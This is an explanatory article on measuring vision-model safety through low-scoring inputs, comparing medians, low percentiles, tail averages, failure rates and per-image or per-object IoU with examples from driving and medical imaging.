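# Measuring the safety of vision models by their worst-scoring inputs

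## Per-image scores, percentiles and the low end of the distribution

A vision model is a program, nearly always a neural network, that describes what is in an image. Driver-assistance systems use vision models to find pedestrians and lane markings in camera pictures, and radiologists use them to outline tumours in scans. To evaluate a model, a tester runs it on a test set (a collection of images for which people have recorded the right answers) and scores its output against those answers. Most published results give the average of these scores.

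A model with a good average score can still do very badly on a few images, and in a car or a hospital those failures may injure someone. Testers who worry about this score each image separately, sort the scores and look at the lowest ones. Deciding what to report about the lowest scores is harder, and knowing whether they have anything to do with danger is harder still.

### What a model puts out, and how to score it

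A vision model's output depends on the task. In classification, the model gives each possible label, such as "cancer", a number between 0 and 1, and the user picks a threshold (often 0.5) above which the answer counts as yes. In detection, it returns a list of objects, each with a location (usually a box) and a confidence. In semantic segmentation, it labels every pixel, which produces a map of regions such as road, sky, kidney or tumour. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021), a long illustrated catalogue of mistakes in measuring how well such models perform, treats all three tasks as classification problems that differ only in whether the model classifies whole images, objects or pixels.

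Two scores for regions come up constantly, and a small pixel count is enough to define both. Suppose a tumour covers 100 pixels of a scan. The model marks 80 pixels as tumour, and 60 of those really are tumour. So 20 pixels are false alarms and the model has missed 40. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap divided by the area that the two regions cover together:

IoU = 60 / (60 + 20 + 40) = 0.50

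The Dice score is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas:

Dice = (2 × 60) / (100 + 80) = 0.67

Dice and IoU both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match), and either can be calculated from the other, since IoU = Dice / (2 − Dice). They rise and fall together, so for a single region they rank two predictions in the same order. The choice between them matters once scores are averaged, because the formula doesn't generally hold for averages. Two images with Dice scores of 1 and 0.5 have an average Dice of 0.75, which converts to an IoU of 0.60, but their actual IoU scores are 1 and 0.33, which average 0.67. *A Systematic Multi-Dataset, Multi-Seed Evaluation of Preprocessing Strategies*, a study of retinal images, marks its converted IoU values as approximations because its software had kept only averaged Dice scores.

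In detection, testers usually use IoU only to decide whether a predicted box is close enough to a real object to count as a hit, with 0.3 and 0.5 as common cut-offs. They then count hits to calculate recall, the share of real objects that the model found, and precision, the share of its reported objects that were real. The F1 score combines the two, and is the Dice formula applied to objects instead of pixels.

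A per-image score is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how well the model did on one image, with higher being better. For a classifier, it could be the probability that the model gave to the correct label. Most segmentation benchmarks don't report per-image scores. As Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023) point out in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, the standard IoU adds up pixels over the entire dataset before dividing, so it gives one figure per class and no scores by which to sort the images.

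### Twenty scores

Here are twenty invented per-image scores, already in order:

0.12, 0.38, 0.62, 0.70, 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.84, 0.85, 0.87, 0.88, 0.89, 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.94, 0.95, 0.96

| Measure | How to get it | Value | What it tells a reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Total (15.80) divided by 20 | 0.79 | The general level, with good images making up for bad ones |
| Median | Halfway between the 10th and 11th scores | 0.86 | Half the images score above this and half below |
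| 5th percentile | The score that 5% of images (here, one) fall at or below | 0.12 | One image in twenty comes out this badly or worse |
| Worst-10% average | Mean of the two lowest scores | 0.25 | How bad the worst tenth is, taken together |
| Failure rate below 0.5 | Two images out of twenty | 10% | How often the model falls short of a standard fixed beforehand |

The last three rows show that the model gets one image in ten badly wrong, although it looks decent from the first two rows. The median would still be 0.86 if the two bad images had scored zero.

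The 5th percentile in the third row depends on the rule used to compute it. The definition above gives 0.12, but statistical software often interpolates between neighbouring scores, and the default setting of NumPy, a widely used Python library, returns 0.37 for the same twenty scores. On a few thousand images the two rules would nearly always agree closely. Because they can differ this much on a small set, a report that quotes a low percentile should say how many images it is based on.

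The fourth row is a tail average, the mean score of the worst q% of images. When computing it, Wang and colleagues round the number of images down but always include at least one. *RankSEG-RMA* (2025), which presents a segmentation algorithm, reports the same kind of average on the grounds that safety-critical uses call for it.

Real models can score much worse at the low end than the invented one. Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks and tested them on 12 datasets. They calculated the tail average separately for each object class, then averaged across classes. On PASCAL Context, a photograph dataset, the networks' mean IoU calculated this way ranged from 46% to 60% over all images, but was zero for every network over the worst 1%.

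### Why safety evaluation looks at the low end

Harm comes from particular failures. If a car's detector misses a child in the road, having found the previous ten thousand pedestrians does not help that child. In an average, however, good results on other images offset the miss. Raising the score by 0.02 on each of fifty images, perhaps by drawing slightly tighter outlines, lifts the mean exactly as much as turning one complete miss into a perfect result.

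Safety engineers also use averages, and reducing expected harm is a sensible goal, but mean IoU averages overlap rather than harm. The two measures would agree only if every lost hundredth of overlap did the same damage wherever it occurred, which is implausible for pedestrians or tumours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that even the mean loss is the wrong summary where losses have a long tail, meaning that a few outcomes are far worse than the rest. Its example is nuclear regulation, where regulators require redundancy, several layers of defence and continuing checks on the assumptions behind the safety case, rather than judging a plant by its expected outcome.

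A detector's F1 score can stay high while a collision becomes more likely. In *EPSM*, Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) simulated a car approaching an intersection where its detector missed one vehicle, which was coming from the left and on course to hit the car. They scored each frame with F1 and with their own safety score, which weights each missed object by how soon a collision threatens and how badly it would injure people. Over 28 frames, the safety score fell from 0.74 to 0.04. The F1 score stayed between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector was finding the other objects around the car, and one miss among many hits lowers F1 only slightly.

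The researchers constructed this case, using a statistical imitation of a detector to produce such misses at will, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. It is also weaker evidence against sorting by score than it first seems. The F1 score averaged 0.97 across all their accident scenarios, so a frame at 0.76 would be near the bottom of a sorted list, even though it is well above a failure threshold of 0.5.

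Developers usually claim progress by reporting that a new version has raised the median or mean score by some number of points. Every measure in the table above is meant to help show what such a gain means for the inputs on which failure is dangerous. None of them can show this alone, because all five are computed from scores, and a score is only a stand-in for what people care about. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke et al., 2022) draws a comparison with medicine, where doctors judge a new treatment by survival and complication rates, whereas developers judge image-processing software by metrics that should be proxies for such outcomes but often are not.

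### Low-scoring, rare and hazardous inputs

The "tail" of a vision model's performance can mean images with low scores, images of unusual things, or images from dangerous situations. The literature conflates these meanings. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) defines a safety-critical scenario as one in which the car causes or nearly causes a collision, or needs an extreme manoeuvre to avoid one. It also calls such scenarios "corner cases" and "long-tail events", though many long-tail events involve no collision.

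An image's score depends on the model and the scoring rule, so changing either may change which images score lowest. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, compared two driving planners, programs that choose the path a car will take, on 151 difficult scenes. The two planners' worst tenths overlapped by 56% when scenes were ranked by distance from an expert driver's path, but by only 25% when they were ranked by a score based on human ratings. The worst images seem to vary less between models in segmentation, where Wang and colleagues found that most of their networks agreed on them in several datasets. Some of those images had poor light or very small objects. Others may have scored low because they were labeled wrongly, since a wrong label can reduce a good prediction's score to zero.

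Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at the self-driving company Waymo, in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022), call an object rare if the training data contain little that resembles it, such as an oddly shaped vehicle or a pedestrian in a Halloween costume. They call an object hard if the image itself leaves the answer in doubt, as when the object is far away or mostly behind something else. Models tend to do poorly on both, but more training examples help with rare objects and do very little for a car that the sensor can barely pick up. Rare or hard scenes need not be dangerous. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026), which introduces a dataset of unusual driving scenes, counts night-time scenes as long-tail because 88% of its recordings come from daytime, so even an empty street at night is included.

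A hazardous input is an image from a situation in which a wrong output could contribute to harm. Whether an image is hazardous depends on what is happening around the camera and on what the rest of the system will do with the output. For example, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers a detector's recall exactly as much as missing a car 10 metres straight ahead on a collision course. They took the errors of three detection systems on two driving datasets and estimated how hard the vehicle would have to brake for each object it had missed, and how much speed it would lose because of each object it had falsely detected. Between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below their thresholds for a critical event. The dangerous share is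 probably smaller than the remaining 7% to 35%, because their collision check ignored lanes, and on one dataset about 90% of the missed cars that it flagged as critical were not in the vehicle's path.

A hazardous input can also look ordinary. *Risk-Controllable Multi-View Diffusion for Driving Scenario Generation* (2026) tracks risk frame by frame through ordinary traffic and finds that it rises sharply halfway through a routine turn, when the car has its side to oncoming traffic. The paper also shows that rarity and severity do go together in opposite-direction crashes, which make up only about 2% of crashes but are fatal roughly 3.2% of the time, a much higher share than usual.

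Two predictions for the same object can have identical scores but differ in how dangerous they are. *EC-IoU* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with pairs of predicted boxes that each have an IoU of about 0.7 with the real object. One box covers the side nearest the approaching car, while the other leaves that side exposed, so a planner relying on it would overestimate the room available. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example from medicine, a scan on which the model finds nearly all the diseased pixels but misses some small lesions entirely.

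Some dataset builders now try to judge rarity and danger separately. *nuReasoning* (2026), a collection of unusual driving scenes, used a language model to assess each clip for safety and for rarity, and instructed it not to give a high rating for an unusual object unless the object affects what the car does. The two assessments were then combined into a single ten-point score. The top band includes both imminent collisions and "highly atypical hazards", so a user who sees only the final score cannot tell how much of it reflects danger and how much reflects rarity.

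The three groups overlap, so the bottom of the sorted list is a reasonable place to start looking for safety problems. Gamerdinger and colleagues report that detection quality and safety were either both high or both low in most of their scenes. But high-scoring inputs can still be unsafe. Sun and colleagues asked annotators whether each planned path added a threat compared with the expert's path, and the annotators flagged 40% of the paths with the highest human-rating scores. That is a high share for the best-scoring group, though it is not a crash rate, because the annotators were told to flag any plausible risk, including risks that might come to nothing.

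## What a median gain leaves out

Suppose a new version of a segmentation model raises the median IoU from 0.80 to 0.84. Whether it is safer depends on how much harm results from each score and how often the model gets scores that lead to harm, and the median gives very little information about either.

### Expected harm

Let S be the model's score on an image picked at random from those it will process in use, and let h(S) be the resulting harm. Worse outputs do more harm, so h falls as S rises, except over ranges where it stays flat. Expected harm is the average of h(S) over these images.

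The EU's AI Act similarly defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be (European Commission, *Article 3*). It doesn't specify how to combine the two, and averaging is the simplest way.

The easiest case is a harm that happens below some threshold t and not above it. Say a car brakes in time whenever the predicted box overlaps the pedestrian well enough, and otherwise hits them. Then h(S) is a constant c for scores below t and zero for the rest, so

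expected harm = c × (failure rate at t)

A median above the threshold t shows only that the model fails on at most half of the images. If t is 0.5, the median could be 0.84 whether the model fails on 49% of images or on one in a million.

Engineers can sometimes calculate t, the lowest IoU that is still safe. *Unaligned but Safe* (2022) notes that a system can compensate for imprecise boxes by enlarging all of them, and that the lower the IoU it has to tolerate, the more it must enlarge them. A team that knows how much enlargement its planner can accommodate can work out t from that limit. For the widths of cars, the paper compares the enlargement needed in the geometric worst case with what a detector's actual boxes needed. The two were close at IoU thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.1 and 0.2 the actual boxes needed far less, so a low threshold calculated from geometry alone is conservative.

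Researchers have made the same complaint about medians in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error and each is scored on a suite of tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out that a program can score zero on nearly half the tasks without changing its median. On one benchmark they study, a set of 26 Atari games, a program could drop to zero on its twelve worst games and keep the same median. Their objection is that this makes the median a poor guide to overall performance, not that it hides danger, but the same arithmetic applies to images. On a test set of 1,001 images, a model could miss everything in the worst 500 without changing its median.

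Harm is often a matter of degree. Suppose that a score below 0.5 does 1 unit of harm and a score below 0.2 does 10. An image under 0.2 is also under 0.5, so

expected harm = 1 × (failure rate at 0.5) + 9 × (failure rate at 0.2)

Enough small steps like these can add up to any h that falls as scores rise and reaches zero at a perfect score. For any such h, expected harm is therefore a weighted sum of failure rates, with the most weight on the thresholds where h drops most steeply.

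If every threshold gets the same weight, the sum is 1 minus the mean score. Ma (2026) uses the complementary relation in *Where Grounding Accuracy Lives on the IoU Curve*, plotting the share of outputs above each IoU threshold and noting that the area under the curve is the mean IoU. The median is a single point on that curve, the threshold at which half the outputs fail. Raising the score of an image in the middle of the list from 0.80 to 0.84 reduces harm only if h drops somewhere between those two scores.

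A gain at one threshold need not carry over to another. Ma tested a method for refining the boxes that a vision-language model (one that takes both images and text) draws around described objects. On 30,969 descriptions, the share of boxes with an IoU above 0.5 rose by 0.8 percentage points, but the share above 0.9 did not change. Re-examining small objects at higher resolution had raised the share above 0.9 by 1.2 points, but the method's later steps reversed that gain.

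### Three models

In an invented example, three models are tested on 1,000 images, 940 ordinary and 60 hazardous. Model A is the current version, and B and C are candidates to replace it. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model's score depends only on whether the image is ordinary or hazardous.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 940 ordinary images | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
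| Score on the 60 hazardous images | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Median | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.764 | 0.796 | 0.788 |
| 5th percentile | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Failure rate below 0.5 | 6% | 6% | 0% |

B ranks first by both the median and the mean, but last by the 5th percentile, where C ranks first. A developer who picks B for its median gets slightly better outlines on ordinary images but half the old score on hazardous ones. C triples the score on hazardous images and leaves the median unchanged. C also raises the mean, but B raises it more because ordinary images outnumber hazardous ones by nearly sixteen to one.

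Under the harm formula, a median gain overstates the safety benefit when it comes from images that were already good enough. It understates the benefit when an update lifts images out of the dangerous range without changing the median. Rankings on real data can also change when models are compared by their low scores. *Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (Roß, Reinke and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest to outline surgical instruments in which the team that won the accuracy ranking on Dice came fourth by 5th percentile, with 0.34 against the leader's 0.52.

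A and B both have a failure rate of 6% at a threshold of 0.5. B is more dangerous only if h is higher at a score of 0.10 than at 0.20, for instance because the car slows down at 0.20 but not at 0.10. If the car drives on as though nobody were there at either score, B does no more harm than A and differs only in drawing better outlines.

C beats A without any such assumption, since it does at least as well on every image. More generally, one model stochastically dominates another if it has at least as large a share of scores above every threshold and a larger share above some. The dominant model's expected harm is then no higher for any h that depends only on the score. Agarwal and colleagues report that dominance is rare on benchmarks with many tasks because the curves usually cross, as those of A and B do here. Choosing between models whose curves cross requires some assumption about h.

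That view can be fairly rough. Going from A to B gains 0.04 on each of the 940 ordinary images, or 37.6 in total, and loses 0.10 on each of the 60 hazardous ones, or 6 in total. Suppose harm is proportional to the score lost, but at a higher rate on hazardous images. Then B is safer than A unless that rate is more than about 6.3 times the rate on ordinary images. Between B and C, the threshold is only 1.25 times. If the ordinary images show sky and trees and the hazardous ones show pedestrians, both thresholds are easy to exceed. If the two groups are common and uncommon kinds of lesion, it is much less clear that the rate is more than 6.3 times as high.

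Agarwal and colleagues also propose the "optimality gap", which can serve as h. It is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target, with no credit for exceeding it. With a target of 0.80, the gaps are 0.036 for A, 0.042 for B and 0.012 for C, so C ranks first and B last. The ranking depends on the target, however. Their default is 1.0, which represents human-level play on the Atari games, where good programs score many times higher. Per-image scores cannot exceed 1, so for a vision model the default gives 1 minus the mean and ranks B first again.

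The 5th percentile works here partly because 6% of the test images are hazardous, so it falls among them. If only 40 of the thousand images were hazardous, it would fall among the ordinary ones and rank B first, as the median does.

### Identical scores on different images

An update can also do damage that no percentile picks up, high or low. Here are the scores of an old and a new version of a model on five images:

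| Image | Old score | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | +0.10 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.60 | +0.50 |

Both versions have the same five scores: 0.10, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90. Their means, medians, tail averages and failure rates are therefore identical, and so is their expected harm under any h that depends only on the score. But the new version does badly on image 1, which the old version handled well. If image 1 shows a child in the road and image 5 shows a traffic cone, the new version is much more dangerous.

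A new image classifier often gets some images wrong that the old one got right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Positive-Congruent Training*, call these images negative flips. They compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same photographs from different random starting points. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they differed on 10.4%. If the differences split evenly, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images and correct errors on as many.

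An update that lowers a model's overall error rate can still introduce errors on images the old model classified correctly. In *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) replaced a small network with a larger one that also had to recognise twice as many kinds of object. On the original kinds, the error rate fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, because the larger network corrected the old one's errors on roughly 9.4% of the images but made new errors on 6.1%. When they trained the larger network to preserve what the old one had got right, new errors fell to 3.8% of the images and the overall error rate fell to 19.2%. The test images were everyday photographs, so these figures don't measure how often the new errors would hurt anyone.

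The five images also show why the difference of two percentiles is not the percentile of the differences. The median is 0.70 for both versions, a difference of zero, but the median of the last column is +0.10. At the low end, the worst score is 0.10 for both versions, but the worst change is a drop of 0.80. Calculating a percentile involves sorting each version's scores separately. The third-lowest old score belongs to image 3 and the third-lowest new score to image 4, so subtracting one from the other compares two different images. The difference of two means does equal the mean of the differences, because the order in which scores are added doesn't matter.

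Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, make the same point about experiments in economics. They note that the two quantities agree if the treatment leaves everyone's rank unchanged, which they consider implausible in many settings. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects for Networks, Panels, and other Outcome Matrices* (2022) cites a standard result that the squared difference at each percentile, averaged over all percentiles, is never larger than the average squared change per individual. For the five images, the first figure is 0 and the second is 0.184. By this measure, comparing sorted lists can understate how much an update has changed but can't overstate it.

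Economists usually have to sort the outcomes with and without treatment separately and compare the two lists, because they see each person either with the treatment or without it. A tester can run both versions of a model on the same image, and so should subtract the two scores for each image first and then sort the differences.

Swapped failures matter because the same score can be more harmful on one image than on another, as with the child and the traffic cone. They also matter because the people and software around a model have often adapted to its old mistakes. A radiologist who knows that a program struggles at the top of the spleen will check there, and will probably not check wherever the next version has started to fail. Athey and Imbens reason that a policymaker who has to choose one treatment for everybody should look only at the two overall distributions, since who gains and who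 loses doesn't alter the total. This is a reasonable argument, and it would give a developer no reason to prefer either of the two versions above, but it assumes that a given score is equally harmful on every image and ignores how people and software have adapted.

In *Robustness Evaluation of a Foundation Segmentation Model Under Simulated Domain Shifts*, Basu (2026) altered 1,051 slices from abdominal CT scans to imitate differences between scanners, then tested typical performance and failures separately. Basu used one statistical test to check whether the typical per-slice change in Dice differed from zero, and another to check whether slices had crossed the failure threshold of 0.5. One brightness change lowered the typical score by a tiny but statistically significant amount, while the number of failed slices fell from seven to six. With so few failures, the second test could have detected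 only a large change.

### When a median gain is a fair guide

If an update raises every image's score equally, the median gain is also the gain for the worst-scoring images. For example, if a cleaner picture adds 0.04 to every score, the median and the 5th percentile both rise by 0.04, and the median is more convenient to report. Harm may not change, though, because images that failed at 0.20 now fail at 0.24. Even when every score rises equally, the median is a good guide to harm only if h is close to a straight line.

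Low scores can also be harmless, in which case a worse tail is no reason to reject a better median. On the unaltered slices in Basu's study, the median Dice score was 0.94 and seven slices scored below 0.5. Basu attributes the worst results to slices near the edge of the spleen, where little or none of the organ is visible. A model that misses a few pixels there can score zero on the slice and still get the organ's volume almost exactly right, so an update that fixed all seven slices might not help any patient.

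Radiotherapy has better evidence on this, because planners can calculate the radiation dose that results from a wrongly drawn organ. According to a review, *Salivary glands auto-segmentation in head and neck radiotherapy*, a small error where the dose changes steeply can substantially alter the estimated dose to an organ while hardly affecting its Dice score, and a larger error in a region of uniformly low dose may have little effect on the dose. The review cites a study of 20 patients in which geometric scores had little or no correlation with dose differences for most organs. *Analyzing the Relationship between Dose and Geometric Agreement Metrics for Auto-Contouring* found a moderate correlation for clinicians' edits to automatic outlines, and found that an organ's distance from the treated region helped identify cases where similar outlines gave different doses. In such cases h has to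 depend on where the error is as well as on the score, and neither a median nor a low percentile can replace it.

The case against medians is weakest when harm builds up from many moderate errors. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* reports that one product outlined the heart, breasts, trachea and spinal cord with moderate accuracy and some systematic variation. The average ratio of automatic to manual volume ranged from 0.76 to 1.56 across these structures. A program that draws an organ slightly too large in every patient may never produce an outline that looks like a failure. Any harm is spread over all the patients, so h is steep in the middle of the range, where most of the scores are. A rise in the median then measures the benefit better than a rise in the 5th percentile would.

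### The case for the median

Developers have sound reasons to favour medians. Scores tend to cluster near the median, so adding or removing a few images hardly changes it, whereas the 5th percentile of a 200-image test set depends on about ten images. Athey and Imbens recommend comparing percentiles, including the median, when a few extreme values make the mean hard to estimate precisely. The median is also less sensitive to labelling errors. If annotators mislabelled 30 images out of 1,000 and each of those scores zero, they make up most of the lowest 50 and can lower the 5th percentile a lot, but the median barely changes.

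The median is less stable than it sounds. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that researchers would need 50 to 100 training runs per game to get reasonably stable medians on their 26 games, when most published work used three to five. Detecting a 10% improvement took 100 runs. In *Is the winner really the best?*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) resampled the test cases of medical segmentation contests held in 2015 and recorded how often the original winner still came first. Rankings by mean were significantly more stable than rankings by median. A typical contest in the field has only 20 test cases, so the median is the average of just the middle two scores.

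Agarwal's group proposes replacing the median with the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, which gives a stable estimate from far fewer runs. For safety purposes it has much the same defect as the median, because it discards the lowest quarter of the scores. All 60 hazardous images in the three-model example would drop out of the calculation.

Bad labels have little effect on the median because it doesn't depend on how low the lowest scores go, but for the same reason it is unaffected by a missed pedestrian. Looking through the lowest-scoring images and correcting their labels deals with bad labels without hiding missed pedestrians. Comparing two versions of a model image by image also helps, since a mislabelled image that scores zero under both shows no change. But if the old version made the same mistake as the annotator and the new one gets the image right,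 the improvement shows up as a new failure.

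## Scoring each image so that its failure shows

The measures described so far all need a separate score for each image. The standard benchmark figure for segmentation doesn't provide one, and a classifier's answer is only right or wrong. In both cases the tester has to decide what to score (an object, an image, a video clip, a patient) before sorting the scores.

### Pooling pixels over the whole dataset

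The dataset-level IoU for a class such as "car" uses totals over all the images:

dataset-level IoU = (total TP) / (total TP + total FP + total FN)

TP (true positives) are correctly marked pixels, FP (false positives) are false alarms and FN (false negatives) are misses. The PASCAL VOC contest adopted this measure in 2008 because its previous one ignored false alarms, so a model could raise its score by marking too many pixels. Many other benchmarks later adopted the measure too.

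Every pixel counts equally, so large objects dominate the total. Wang and colleagues give an example from Mapillary Vistas, a collection of street photographs, in which the front wheel of one car covers about 600,000 pixels and another entire car covers about 1,000. Missing that wheel would count as much as missing about 600 cars of the second size.

### Scoring images and objects separately

The finer scores that Wang and colleagues propose start from the same ratio, calculated for one class c in one image i:

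IoU(i, c) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Averaging IoU(i, c) over the classes present in an image gives a per-image score. Averaging it over the images that contain a class gives a per-class score. Where annotators have outlined each object separately, a tester can also score each object, or instance:

per-instance IoU = TP / (TP + FN + the object's share of FP)

A semantic segmentation model labels pixels as "car" without distinguishing one car from another. The found and missed pixels of each car are known exactly, but a false alarm (a pixel wrongly labeled "car") belongs to no particular car. Wang's group therefore divides the false alarms in an image among its objects in proportion to their size.

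Here is an invented example with four cars in three images:

| Image | Car | Pixels in car | Pixels found | False alarms in image | Per-instance IoU | IoU for "car" in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Near | 100,000 | 95,000 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | Middle distance | 9,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Far | 1,000 | 0 | (same 1,000) | 0 | (same 0.82) |
| 3 | Far | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

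The dataset-level IoU is 104,000 / 112,000 = 0.93, although the model missed two of the four cars completely. The average IoU is 0.59 over images and 0.46 over cars. If a new version found both distant cars perfectly, the dataset-level IoU would rise by less than 0.02, while the average over images would rise to 0.95.

The per-image score can hide failures too. Image 2 scores 0.82 even though the model missed a car, because the other car is nine times as large. Averaging over classes can hide even more. An image in Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from 50 cities, contains on average about 12 of the dataset's 19 classes. If a model scores 0.9 on eleven of them and misses the only pedestrian, the per-image score is still 0.825. Someone worried about pedestrians should therefore sort the images by IoU(i, pedestrian).

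### When the class is not in the image

An image without pedestrians has no obvious pedestrian score. Wang and colleagues use these rules:

| In the annotation | In the prediction | Several classes | One class against background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | IoU | IoU |
| Yes | No | 0 | 0 |
| No | Yes | No score | 0 |
| No | No | No score | 1 |

An earlier rule gave 0 in the third row for several classes as well. The paper compares the two rules on an image of four pixels. Say two are road and two are car, and the model gets one of each right but labels the others truck and bus. Road and car each score 0.5. The image's average is 0.5 if truck and bus get no score, but 0.25 if both score 0. Changing the rule lowered one network's average from 70% to 56% on Cityscapes, and from 47% to 20% on ADE20K, which has 150 classes. Scores from two papers can't be compared unless both used the same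 rule.

Leaving out a class's score on images that don't contain that class keeps a few stray pixels from weighing as much as a missed object, and those pixels still count as misses for their true class. This is sensible when misses are the main danger. But if the model labels part of an empty road as a pedestrian, the image gets no pedestrian score, and the road class loses only a few pixels. If such an error could make the car brake hard, the tester needs a separate count of false alarms on images without pedestrians.

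The last column has the opposite problem. If the model marks one stray pixel on a healthy scan, that scan scores 0, the same as a scan on which the model missed a large tumour. Healthy scans could then fill most of the bottom of the sorted list, so it makes sense to sort scans with and without tumours separately.

### The trucks in Cityscapes

The truck class in Cityscapes shows how much the choice matters. Wang and colleagues compared UNet, a network design popular in medical imaging, with DeepLabV3, which has an extra component for taking in a wider area of the picture. At dataset level, UNet's truck IoU was 65.58%, about 16 points below DeepLabV3's 81.48%. Averaged over images, the gap was less than one point (53.00% against 53.87%), about the size of the variation between repeated training runs.

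The paper's explanation is that UNet does poorly on trucks close to the camera, which are large in the picture, but can identify small objects. Trucks are an extreme case, since the overall rankings of the 15 networks changed little between the two measures.

For road safety, this result counts both for and against per-image scoring, though it is usually read as a point in favour. A truck that fills the picture is close to the car, and may well be the one the car is about to hit. Here the dataset-level figure showed a weakness on nearby trucks that the per-image average hid. Correcting a bias towards large objects is an improvement only if an object's size in the image is unrelated to the danger it poses. Sorting the scores separately for near and distant trucks would show both kinds of failure.

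### Right-or-wrong answers

Classifiers have a different problem. Suppose a classifier gets a share e of its images wrong, and the tester wants the average error over the worst share a. Sorting puts the wrong answers first. If e is at least a, the worst share consists entirely of wrong answers and its average error is 1. If e is smaller than a, the worst share contains all the wrong answers and some right ones, so its average error is e/a. In short:

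average error over the worst share a = min(1, e/a)

If each image scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average error over the worst 5% of images is the overall error rate divided by 5%, up to a maximum of 100%. A classifier with an error rate of 3% has a tail average of 60%, whichever images it gets wrong. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) derive this formula in *Boosted CVaR Classification* and conclude that the classifier with the lowest average error also has the lowest tail average, so training for the tail gains nothing. Low percentiles are even less useful, because the 5th percentile is 0 if at least 5% of the answers are wrong and 1 otherwise.

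The average error over the worst-scoring images becomes informative again when an image's error can fall between 0 and 1. Zhai and colleagues imagine five classifiers, each 90% accurate, that never make the same mistake, so at least four are right on every image. A system that picks one of the five at random for each image is also 90% accurate, but its average error over the worst 10% of images is 0.2, compared with 1 for each classifier alone. Its mistakes are spread over more images, so no image is certain to fail. Whether that is safer depends on whether the system gets another chance to classify the image.

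A tester can get graded scores from an ordinary classifier by altering each image many times and counting how often the answer stays right. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability of a right answer under such changes "probabilistic robustness" and uses it to compare 229 trained models. If a model recognises a stop sign in 97 of 100 slightly altered copies, the image scores 0.97. An image it barely recognises might score 0.55, though a test on the originals alone would count both as right. The score is only as relevant as the alterations, so one based on small random pixel changes may reveal little about how the model performs in fog.

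Researchers can also score each alteration instead of each image. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested vision-language models on pictures altered in 133 ways and calculated accuracy for each. It reports the largest drop and the share of alterations that made a model lose more than a tenth of its original accuracy. On one set of questions, InternVL3.5-4B lost that much on 13 of the 133, or 9.8%. How bad a picture looked to a person was a poor guide to how much accuracy fell. A mild glass-like blur lowered the models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, but severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6.

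Each alteration counts once, however common it is, so these shares aren't failure rates in use. For example, turning the picture upside down was among the most damaging alterations, but few car cameras are mounted upside down.

### Accuracy over groups and clips

Another way to get graded scores is to group the images and calculate accuracy for each group. The standard precedent is *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models on data that differ from their training data. In one dataset, models classify buildings and land use in satellite images. A model trained on images from before 2013 was 53.0% accurate on images from 2016 onwards, but only 32.3% accurate in its worst region, Africa. Its accuracy in each of the other four regions was between 55% and 60%.

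On test images from the training years, the model scored 69.1% for Africa, well above the average of 59.7%. A tester who checked the regions only on these older images would have had no reason to worry about Africa. The researchers suggest that the mix of buildings in Africa differs from that in other regions and may have changed more over the period.

For a dataset of text product reviews, Koh and colleagues calculate the model's accuracy for each reviewer and report the 10th percentile, which was 53.8% against an average of 71.9%. Roughly a third of that gap would have appeared by chance. Each reviewer contributed 75 reviews, and if the model had been equally accurate for everyone, the 10th percentile would still have been only 65.4%. A low percentile over small groups means little without this comparison, because with ten reviews each, chance alone would have put the 10th percentile at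 50%, below the observed figure.

Worst-group accuracy is still used on current models. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) defines it as the lowest accuracy in any group, where each group combines a correct answer with an attribute that might mislead the model. In a test of hair-colour recognition, the four groups combine blonde or not blonde with male or female, and accuracy is typically lowest on blond men, the rarest group. Its weakness as a measure is that somebody has to think of the groups beforehand. If nobody recorded which images were taken in tunnels, a model that fails in tunnels may still have acceptable accuracy in every group.

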